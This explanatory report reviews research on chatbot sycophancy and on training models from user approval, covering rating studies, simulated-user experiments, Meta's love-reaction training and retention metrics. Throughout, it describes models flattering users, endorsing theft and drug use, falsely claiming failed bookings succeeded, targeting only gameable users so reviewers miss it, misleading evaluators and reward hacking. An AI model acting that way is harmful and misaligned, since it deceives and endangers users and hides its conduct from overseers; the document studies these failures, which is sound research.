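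Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of answers. They usually preferred an answer that corrected a misconception and explained the correction to one that endorsed the misconception. They became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

These crowdworkers had not written the prompt and were not chosen for holding the false belief. Sharma and colleagues expected such independent judges to be more reliable, so real users might be worse judges.

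### What happened when developers optimised for those choices

The Claude 2 preference model had learned what was helpful from people's choices and what was harmless from an AI's. Sharma and colleagues measured how it affected several sycophantic habits, with mixed results:

| Habit | Choosing the best of up to 32 answers | Reinforcement learning for Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Praising a text more when the user likes it | No clear reduction reported | Increased |
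| Changing a factual answer to suit the user's guess | Decreased | No clear increase reported |
| Repeating a user's mistake | Decreased | Increased |

A model repeats a user's mistake when, for example, it discusses a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's because the user said she wrote it. This behavior became less common under one method and more common under the other, although both used the same preference model. The starting models and prompts differed, so we can't predict the effect of training from the preference model alone. The behaviors existed before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had contributed to them.

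The preference model chose less sycophantic answers when the researchers added a request for truthful ones to the start of each conversation, so it could apparently have done better.

They also asked a model to write sycophantic replies to the misconceptions and sampled 4,096 for each. For about three quarters of the hardest misconceptions, at least one reply was truthful, but the preference model picked a truthful reply for only about a quarter. A preference model that usually favours truthful replies can therefore still pick a false one when there are thousands of persuasive alternatives.

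### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

An answer about a personal conflict, such as whether you were right to leave your sister off the guest list, is harder to judge than a factual one because you can't look it up and you have a stake in it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how people respond when a chatbot sides with them in such conflicts.

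Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models affirm users' actions. In the journal version of their study, published in *Science*, they report that the models did so 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers judge who was wrong. The forum had ruled against every one of these posters, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

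The forum's verdict isn't the only reasonable standard. Meng (2026) questioned the method in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers accept that any single human baseline is imperfect. People use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and they expect different amounts of agreement in each role. The choice of standard affects estimates of how common sycophancy is, but it matters much less for the experiments, which compared two chatbots with each other.

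In one experiment, 804 people each read one of four posts from the forum and imagined themselves in the conflict it described. The researchers chose posts that forum users had condemned but GPT-4o had defended. Each participant then read either GPT-4o's defence or a version rewritten to agree with the forum users, assigned at random. The defence came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, months before the update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users.

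In another experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified for half of the participants, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the other half.

Compared with people who got the critical chatbot, those who got the sycophantic one answered as follows:

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
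|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, acting to improve the situation, or changing one's own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues later repeated the imagined-conflict experiment with 801 people and told some of them that a human had written the reply. A sycophantic reply again made people surer they were right (by 43%) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 21%), whoever they thought had written it.

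The gain in rated quality is real but modest, at 0.46 points on a scale from 1 to 7 in the live chats. The margin of error implies that individual ratings varied by about 1.4 points around their average. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random person from the sycophantic group would give a higher rating than a random person from the critical group about 59% of the time. A developer would hardly notice this difference in a few dozen ratings, but would easily detect it in an A/B test with thousands of users and count it as a success.

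The critical chatbot in the live study was instructed to find the user's conduct morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done, and few people would want to use such a chatbot again. A chatbot that weighed both sides might have narrowed the gap, or earned higher ratings than both the flattering and the critical chatbots, but the study didn't test one.

Some participants in the live study who became less willing to make amends may also have been right, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts and no forum had judged them. The imagined conflicts are stronger evidence because strangers had already found the person in the wrong, and participants still gave higher ratings to the answer that defended that person.

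Only one person in each quarrel rated the chatbot. The other person, such as a sister who didn't get an apology, had no way to rate it. The sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may be part of why people became less willing to apologise. Users who are pleased with a reply have little reason to notice that it leaves out the other person's side.

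### When flattery stops working

Cheng and colleagues found little sign that people discount advice that always takes their side. Participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" and "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as those who had talked to the critical one.

The flattery was often hard to see. Stanford University (2026) described a user who asked whether it was wrong to have spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. It never said the user was right, and it sounded more like a counsellor than a flatterer.

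In remarks reported in The Indian Express' *Top AI chatbots endorsed harmful user behaviour in 51% of cases*, Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, said people know that chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. People may know that chatbots flatter in general and still take a particular reply at face value, especially when it agrees with them.

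The imagined conflicts also provide some evidence of when flattery earns less. Some participants read replies in the casual, intimate tone of a close friend, and others read the same content in a neutral tone. Cinoo Lee, another of the researchers, told reporters that tone "made no difference" (ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* carried the remark). That holds for how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends. But tone did affect how much they trusted the chatbot's morals, a measure that includes whether it seemed truthful and genuine. The published estimates imply these differences from a neutral, critical reply, on a scale from 0 to 7:

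| Content of the reply | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Criticised the user | 0 (baseline) | +0.41 |
| Sided with the user | +0.61 | +0.39 |

When the AI's tone was neutral, people trusted it considerably more if it sided with them than if it criticized them, but when its tone was warm, siding with them earned no extra trust. Sycophancy also made people more willing to return, by about 0.8 points with a neutral tone and about 0.3 with a warm one, although the statistical evidence that warmth reduced this effect is borderline.

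People may become suspicious of a chatbot's agreement when it also says things like "I'm here for you". The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it fits the complaints of April 2025, which were mostly about excessive praise. A friendly chatbot that criticised users gained about as much moral trust as a friendly one that agreed with them, which gives developers some hope.

Disguised flattery may be the more serious problem. In the experiment that varied the supposed author, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, making them surer that they were right and even less willing to make amends. This gives some support to Steven Adler's worry that developers may train away only the flattery people notice.

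Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences might change if they recognized the sycophancy, much as we stop trusting a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. They propose testing disclaimers and lessons in how chatbots behave. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply didn't weaken its effect, so a useful warning would probably need to include more than that disclosure.

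### Thumbs on real conversations with Claude

Participants in the live study received $4 for a 20-minute session, whereas people who use a chatbot in ordinary life choose their own subject and may talk for hours. *Who's in Charge?* examines how everyday users rated Claude. Mrinank Sharma, who also led the 2023 study of sycophancy, and three co-authors sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025.

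They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't really their own, or with actions that went against their values. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining conversations for each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. The upper two levels looked like this:

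| What the conversation might distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude validates questionable beliefs or leaves them unchallenged | Claude confirms delusions or provides fabricated information |
| Value judgments | The user regularly asks Claude to decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgment to Claude |
| Actions | The user delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in different areas of life |

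The researchers compared the classifier with human labels and found that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation mild would be within one level on all but the severe ones. The classifications are probably accurate enough to compare large groups, but not to judge reliably how serious any one conversation was.

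For all three risks, conversations classed as moderate or severe had a higher positivity rate than user-rated conversations overall. The pattern held in every subject area, so it can't be explained by people giving higher ratings when they discuss relationships than when they fix code.

Flattery seems to be an important part of the pattern. In the study's other sample, ordinary conversations from December 2025, Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. Users often asked for validation, received it and then built further claims on it. Severe cases were rare, at 0.076% of conversations, but that would be about 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations a day.

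### Grateful believers and regretful senders

A risky conversation doesn't always do harm, so the researchers also looked for signs that a user had actually been misled. The ratings then split:

| What had happened to the user | Positivity rate |
|---|---|
| Had adopted a false belief | Above the baseline |
| Had made a value judgment that wasn't their own | Well below |
| Had acted against their own values | Well below |

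The researchers' explanation is that people who adopt a false belief often don't know it, while the signs of distorted judgments and actions often include regret. For example, some people regretted sending an ex a message that Claude wrote.

The researchers could identify these cases only from what users wrote in the conversation, which may exaggerate the contrast. They recognized users who had adopted a false belief by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and users who had acted against their values by remarks such as "it wasn't me". People who write grateful messages probably click thumbs-up more often than people who complain. The sample also misses users who later regretted a message but never told Claude.

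### What the Claude ratings can't settle

The higher ratings don't prove that users prefer harmful answers. Users rated whole conversations, so someone may have liked 20 helpful replies and ignored the one that confirmed a delusion. They also had no alternative to compare, so a person who gave a thumbs-up after Claude called their partner "toxic" might have preferred a more careful answer.

The users may also differ. Suppose that devoted users give a thumbs-up in 90% of their rated conversations and casual users in 60%, whatever Claude says. If devoted users have 60% of the risky conversations but only 20% of the others, the positivity rate is 78% for the risky ones and 66% for the rest, even though Claude's answers had no effect on the ratings. This is plausible because many summaries of severe cases describe exchanges of dozens or even hundreds of messages, and people who dislike a chatbot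 rarely talk to it for that long.

The researchers acknowledge a more charitable reading, that people may have a robust desire to defer to someone else. A tired parent who asks Claude to write a difficult email, likes the draft and sends it has delegated an action without necessarily acting against their own values. The categories indicate a potential for harm, and some of those thumbs-up were surely deserved.

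The positivity rate for risky conversations was higher than usual, which counts against the idea that users recognise this kind of answer and dislike it. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues help with the missing comparison, because they assigned people to chatbots at random and still found higher ratings for sycophancy. Those experiments were artificial, but the Claude data came from real conversations, so the two kinds of evidence are stronger together. Several of the people involved in the Claude analysis worked at Anthropic, though its conclusion does not favour the company.

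### Why risky conversations became more common

The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025 but stayed below 10%. It increased sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The new models may have been more sycophantic, perhaps because of user feedback, but the timing alone doesn't establish this.

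The researchers don't draw that conclusion. A change caused only by the new models should have appeared soon after their release, but the rise continued over several months. People also brought more personal subjects to Claude over the year, but that can't be the whole explanation either, because risky conversations became more common within those subjects too.

Signs of vulnerability, such as acute distress, also increased. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. It is less likely that people in general became steadily more vulnerable over a single year.

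Better models could even produce the rise by giving people less to complain about. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 40 risky ones and 500 complaints about basic failures, such as broken code. If an improved model prevents 400 of those complaints, the same 40 risky conversations are now among only 600 rated ones, and their share rises from 4% to 6.7%.

### A preference model that didn't care either way

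If users rate risky conversations more highly, a preference model might learn to favour them too. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 3,600 conversations, such as a user asking Claude to confirm a dubious claim, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a risky answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which ones were risky.

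The test was to pick the answer a preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets. Suppose half of Claude's answers are risky. If the model always scored risky answers lower than the others, the top answer would be risky 25% of the time in a set of two and 3% of the time in a set of five. If it always scored them higher, those figures would be 75% and 97%. If its scores were unrelated to risk, the figure would stay at 50% at any set size.

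Anthropic's preference model gave much the same results as the indifferent one. Stronger selection didn't change the share of risky answers much. This is better than the thumbs data might have suggested, but it also means that training with this preference model probably wouldn't remove the habit of giving risky answers from a chatbot that already had it.

The result is less certain than it looks because the prompts were artificial and the judge was inconsistent. It sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference, or on answers with identical advice where one added a phrase such as "but you know best". If the judge's labels were partly noise, a preference model's leaning would look weaker than it was.

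Anthropic had also trained its preference model to favour honest and harmless answers, whereas users can give a thumbs-up to an answer that is neither. The researchers didn't test a preference model trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a model might well have given the risky answers higher scores.

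## What models learn when they are trained on user approval

People rate flattering and risky answers only somewhat more highly than others. Training on this small bias might produce a chatbot that is slightly too agreeable, or one that does serious harm. Williams and colleagues tested this by training chatbots on user approval, with language models simulating the users. Within a few rounds, chatbots that had mostly behaved well were encouraging drug use and lying about flight bookings.

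### How the training loop worked

The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations for it, such as a smoker with high blood pressure asking whether it was too late to quit. The chatbot replied, and a language model playing the user rated the reply from 1 to 10. In most settings the simulated user was another copy of Llama, but when the chatbot gave advice on risky decisions, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the user because Llama's reactions weren't realistic enough.

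Companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rather than scores out of ten, so the researchers converted their scores. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest.

They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO needs only individual answers labelled good or bad, not choices between pairs of answers, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It makes the good answers more likely and the bad ones less likely, while limiting how far the model drifts from its earlier behaviour.

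After each round, the updated chatbot held new conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained it again. They stopped when the ratings levelled off and kept the highest-rated version, as a company probably would.

Repeating the loop can make a rare behaviour common. Suppose 1% of replies to gamblers contain a hint of encouragement, and all of these rank in the top sixteenth (6.25%). They then make up 16% of the good examples. If the chatbot copied its good examples exactly, 16% of its next replies would contain encouragement. That would more than fill the top sixteenth, so from then on only the most encouraging replies would count as good. KTO doesn't copy examples this directly, but it also builds each round on replies that the previous round made more common.

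### What the chatbots learned in four settings

| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the desire and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | Not hearing that a booking had failed | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | A good experience after taking a risk | To play down the dangers so that the user takes the risk |
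| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan "clever", told her to watch the inventory closely, and described the theft as borrowing.

The booking conversations covered flights, hotels, restaurants and events. Users tended to give the chatbot low ratings when it mentioned the hidden error, so it stopped doing so.

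The simulated users asking for advice were undecided. One asked whether online bingo was a safe way to relax after work. The researchers had every user who took the risk enjoy it, which could raise that user's ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to omit the dangers, and far more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic for everyone to enjoy the risk, but some real people do enjoy their first evening of gambling and might rate the advice before they lose any money.

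In the political conversations, the chatbot inferred users' opinions from their questions. It often agreed with users in these conversations even before training, so training on user approval strengthened an existing tendency.

### When only one user in 50 is gameable

Every simulated user in these experiments was gameable, which is realistic for hidden booking errors but not for therapy talk. The researchers therefore reran therapy talk with a mix of users, only some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot could read notes on each user's character, which described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

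The chatbot learned to encourage the harmful behaviour of gameable users, who rated that encouragement highly, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when only 2% of users were gameable, and the effect showed little sign of weakening as their share fell. Other users gave encouragement a low rating, so the chatbot could get the highest total rating by telling the two groups apart.

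The chatbot could learn to treat users differently without seeing the word "gullible". In one variation, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage people who liked red and not people who liked blue. It learned this faster than it had with notes about gullibility, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with people described as gullible. In another variation, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to work out who was gameable as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Half the users in these variations were gameable, so the results show that the chatbot could use almost any cue, but not that it would find each one when only 2% of users were gameable.

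A company could easily miss this by reading a sample of conversations. If a chatbot treats only the gameable 2% badly, and does so every time, the chance that 100 randomly chosen conversations contain no bad case is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

or about 13%. A reviewer would have to read about 150 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one bad case, and might then dismiss it as a rare mistake. If the chatbot harmed only a group as small as the 0.07% of users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in OpenAI's estimate, the reviewer would need to read about 4,300. It isn't known whether training could single out so small a group.

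The average rating wouldn't reveal the harm either. It would rise by 0.08 points if gameable users' ratings went from 5 to 9 out of 10 and nobody else's changed.

### Why safety data and a judge helped only partly

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by adding other people's examples of safe and unsafe answers to every round of training. This made little difference in therapy conversations, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the training data. The examples probably taught the chatbot to behave well in other conversations, while feedback from gameable users still rewarded it for behaving badly with them, and a chatbot can learn both behaviors if it can tell these situations apart.

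They also had GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm with a strict cutoff. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining two of the improvements didn't produce a larger one.

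The filter failed in two ways. In therapy talk and politics, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned from the borderline ones that remained and became more harmful than those examples. In booking and advice, the judge missed much of the harm, even though in booking it had access to the error and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception.

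The filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from travelling instead, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" This is probably harder to discover than the lie, because a traveller who decides to stay at home may never learn that the booking system had failed, while one with a false confirmation finds out at the airport.

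### Why standard tests missed the harm

The researchers gave the trained chatbots a public test for toxic language and two sycophancy tests that Sharma and colleagues published in 2023, one on quiz answers and one on praise for texts the user likes. Training often left the scores almost unchanged, even when every user was gameable. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot's scores were no different from the original's. Adding safety data improved some scores but didn't make the therapy conversations much safer.

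These tests missed the harm because their quiz questions don't involve users who depend on the chatbot and want permission to gamble. But the harmful behavior extended beyond the tasks used in training, since a chatbot trained only on giving advice also lied consistently about bookings. A judge could find the more obvious harm by reading conversations similar to those used in training, but usually only the company has such conversations.

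Reading the chatbot's reasoning may not be enough to catch it giving harmful advice. The researchers gave one trained chatbot a private scratchpad and pressed it to explain its motives before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. When a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days was afraid that tiredness would lose him his job, the chatbot reasoned that a small dose was the way to keep it. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence about what the chatbot was really doing, but it does suggest that someone who searched the reasoning for malice would usually find expressions of concern.

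### Simulated users and small models

The researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, so it isn't surprising that the chatbot learned to provide it. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes similar settings, in which researchers can specify these preferences directly. One simulated user "would like to drink and is looking for a reason to justify it". A real person in that position might rate encouragement highly, or might be hoping someone will talk them out of it.

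Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how often it does. Their 2% result also means that the argument holds even if only a few real people rate this way. They didn't use real users because repeatedly releasing a chatbot and collecting ratings would be expensive, and exposing people to such advice may be unethical.

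This reply is reasonable, but a few gameable users aren't enough on their own. They would also have to rate often and consistently, and most users rarely rate anything. A commercial chatbot's training also includes other rewards, such as scores for correctness and safety. The experiments are therefore good evidence that optimizing for approval can produce targeted harm, but weak evidence that any particular company's training has done so.

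Problematic behaviour also increased significantly when the researchers repeated the training with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Leading commercial chatbots are probably much larger. Their safety training may hold up better, but they may also be better at working out which users they can manipulate into giving approval.

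Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. In one case, the user wanted to kill the Queen. This pattern suggests that the training may have contributed, but these were companion apps, which may attract more isolated people than other chatbots do, regardless of how they are trained.

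### Evaluators who accepted wrong answers

To support their simulations, Williams and colleagues cited an experiment with real people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human preferences makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. To score the answers, they tried one scorer trained on people's judgments of similar answers and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They based the reward for programs on passing the two easiest tests, because the evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

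Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. They earned more for correct judgments. After training, evaluators approved more of the answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate:

| Task and scorer | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
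|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes for the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. The model had become better at inventing evidence and at defending wrong answers without contradicting itself. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests.

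In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. Carroll, who had also co-led the experiments with simulated users, was questioning evidence that supported his own earlier argument. They found that the code cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The scorer received none of the story, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was correct.

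The researchers fixed these problems for the scorer trained on Arena votes and switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that could read whole stories. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened stories and the uninformed scorer, training barely improved accuracy.

The failed replication covers only one of the three experiments, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same flaw, since the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the scorer's limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators also have limited information. The paper by Wen and colleagues doesn't mention that the scorer never saw the story.

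The original result is therefore poor evidence that ordinary preference training makes models misleading. It still shows that a model can mislead people after learning to sound right to a scorer that can't check its answers. Users are often in the same position as that scorer, for example when they rate a summary of a contract they haven't read. The corrected experiment is somewhat encouraging, because the model became more accurate when both it and the scorer had the information they needed.

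Chandna and colleagues think the incentive to mislead is real and has already caused problems in products trained on user feedback. Their doubts concern feedback from paid evaluators rather than users.

### Meta's "love" reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* provides better evidence about real users. Meta's researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in the same way, except for the weight they gave to a predicted "love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a reply. All three versions also had rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers then compared the versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts each:

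| Measure | No love reward | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million replies | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The highest weight raised love reactions by 28%, but the helpfulness score, from a separate model trained on expert judgments, fell by 16%. Safety scores also fell. A company that looked only at love reactions would have chosen this version, even though it had the lowest helpfulness score. The lower weight raised love reactions by 9.7%, but that gain is less certain, with a margin of error from under 1% to about 19%.

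The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way its developers didn't intend. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the model learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. It answered one greeting with "It was nice chatting with you" and repeatedly said goodbye to another user who typed gibberish. Both versions trained for love also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question.

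Repeated goodbyes are irritating but much less serious than encouraging someone to steal medicine. The result may have been milder partly because Meta gave approval a minority of the weight, and the rewards for helpfulness and safety limited its effect. The researchers had also noticed that the love scorer gave proper refusals lower scores. Filtering the examples behind this out of its training data barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward instead.

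Meta's study doesn't rule out the targeted harm that Williams and colleagues found in simulation. The researchers measured average scores and looked for changes in tone, but they didn't report how the model treated vulnerable users. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where such users would be most likely to appear.

The researchers preferred the lower weight as a compromise. For future training, they suggest rewarding predicted love only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. This would probably stop the pointless goodbyes, but it wouldn't prevent convincing false answers that also score well for helpfulness.

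### Newer experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2% experiment with real users, but several newer studies address parts of it. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. As the models became more successful, they also behaved worse, sometimes in overtly unsafe ways. Because the audiences were again simulated, the study extends the earlier finding to new areas but does not answer the main objection to it.

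In the 2026 study with the simulated drinker, safety training increased or reduced harm depending on how the researchers had designed the setting. This fits the mixed results that Williams and colleagues got from their safeguards. A safeguard's success in one kind of conversation is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another.

A small group of users can also affect what a model tells everyone else. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that people who could only rate a model's answers could make it spread false information with a small amount of malicious feedback. These raters could mislead other users, whereas the harm in the 2% experiment fell on the gameable users themselves.

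Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has trained its model Composer on the reactions of working programmers. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are modest gains on a task where users can often check the result.

Cursor still found that reward hacking was a particular problem in this kind of training. According to a summary on daily.dev, the model learned to issue broken commands to avoid low scores, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. It asked more questions because a question couldn't count as a bad edit, whereas Meta's model had learned to ask fewer because users gave hearts at the end of a chat. Developers at both companies could spot these habits because they turned up in ordinary use, but they would have had much more trouble spotting one that appeared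 with only one user in 50.

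## Is continued use better evidence than a rating?

Returning to a product takes more time and trust than giving it a thumbs-up. If people abandon products that fail them, retention should reveal many faults that an immediate rating misses. For example, someone may rate a chatbot highly after it confirms their flight, then discover at the airport that the confirmation was false. They will probably book elsewhere next time.

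### What coming back can show

Retention covers every user, so it avoids most of the distortion that comes from who chooses to rate. A user who is still around after three months, the period Nick Turley prefers, has also had many chances to find out whether the chatbot's advice worked. Retention can pick up quality that other engagement metrics miss. On Chai, avoiding replies that users rejected raised retention far more than it lengthened conversations.

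The case for using retention as evidence is strongest when users can tell whether a task is done and can easily switch products. A programmer who has three coding assistants installed and opens the same one every morning for six months has given good evidence that it helps. But retention doesn't reflect errors that users never discover. For example, someone who believes a chatbot's false account of their family history has no more reason to leave than someone who received a true one.

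### Why use can rise without benefit

Messages sent and session length are the weakest engagement metrics, because a bad answer can increase both. If one chatbot settles a question in one reply and another needs four, the worse chatbot has more messages and a longer session.

Short-term retention has a similar flaw. Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 users who want help with a tax form. The better one finishes the job for 900 of them on the first day and the worse one for 600. If everyone with an unfinished form comes back the next day and nobody else does, the better chatbot has next-day retention of 10% and the worse one 40%. Measuring retention over a longer period helps, since most of the frustrated users will eventually try something else.

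Continued use doesn't show that a chatbot is good if people have other reasons to stay. An employee whose company pays for only one chatbot will keep using it. A novelist who has spent a year telling a chatbot about her characters would have to start again with a rival, so she may stay even if the rival writes better. Other people return out of habit, as they might open social media, or because they have grown attached to the chatbot.

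### Impulsive and considered choices

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to conclude that the guest liked it and wanted more.

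Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's preferences as the real ones. The user consumes one item after another, such as posts or videos, or in a chatbot's case exchanges. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability $p$, and the user then carries on without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides. Each item is worth $v$ to the considered self until it has had enough, and after each item it stays interested with probability $q$. Every item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. If the user visits at all, the average visit lasts

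$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

items, and its average net benefit is

$$\frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the first part covers the time the considered self wanted to spend, and the second covers the time the user stayed on from impulse. With $v = 2$ and $W = 1$, the model gives these results:

| Product | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Original ($q = 1/2$, $p = 0$) | 2 | 2 |
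| More interesting ($q = 2/3$, $p = 0$) | 3 | 3 |
| More tempting ($q = 1/2$, $p = 1/2$) | 3 | 1 |
| Very tempting ($q = 1/2$, $p = 3/5$) | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Too tempting ($q = 1/2$, $p = 3/4$) | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |

Making the product more interesting and making it more tempting both lengthen the visit from two items to three, but the first change raises the benefit to 3 and the second cuts it to 1. A company that measures only visit length can't distinguish the two changes, even if it sincerely wants to help its users. Its mistake is in how it interprets their behaviour.

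In the model, retention is some evidence of quality, because the considered self decides whether to visit. But that decision depends only on whether the benefit is above zero. In the example, the user keeps coming back while the benefit falls from 2 to 0.5, then suddenly quits. An A/B test that measured return visits would show no difference between the first four products. Real users differ, so some would leave earlier than others and the return rate would fall more gradually, though still later than the benefit.

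A user's alternatives matter too. Someone whose time is worth 1 per item avoids the "too tempting" product. If another person's time is worth only 0.5, perhaps because they are lonely and have little planned for the evening, the same product gives them a net benefit of 1.5 and they stay for five items on average. Their visit is better than what they would otherwise have done. It would be more worrying if long evenings with a chatbot led friends to stop calling, because the person's alternatives would get worse and they would have more reason to return. Kleinberg and colleagues keep the value of the alternatives, $W$, fixed, so their model doesn't cover this possibility.

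They also assume that users who think carefully can accurately judge what a visit is worth. But if an AI tells a user that their ordinary business plan is brilliant, the user may decide to come back after careful thought and still overestimate what a visit is worth.

### A precedent from Twitter

Social media companies had to interpret engagement long before chatbots became popular. Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when it ranked tweets by predicted engagement than when it showed the newest first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) checked whether users also preferred the tweets that this ranking selected, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

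In February 2023, 806 Twitter users let researchers collect the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown them and the ten newest from accounts they followed. The researchers mixed the two sets and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to see others like it. Tweets chosen by the engagement ranking scored 0.06 standard deviations higher, a barely noticeable difference. Among political tweets, those it chose scored 0.18 standard deviations lower.

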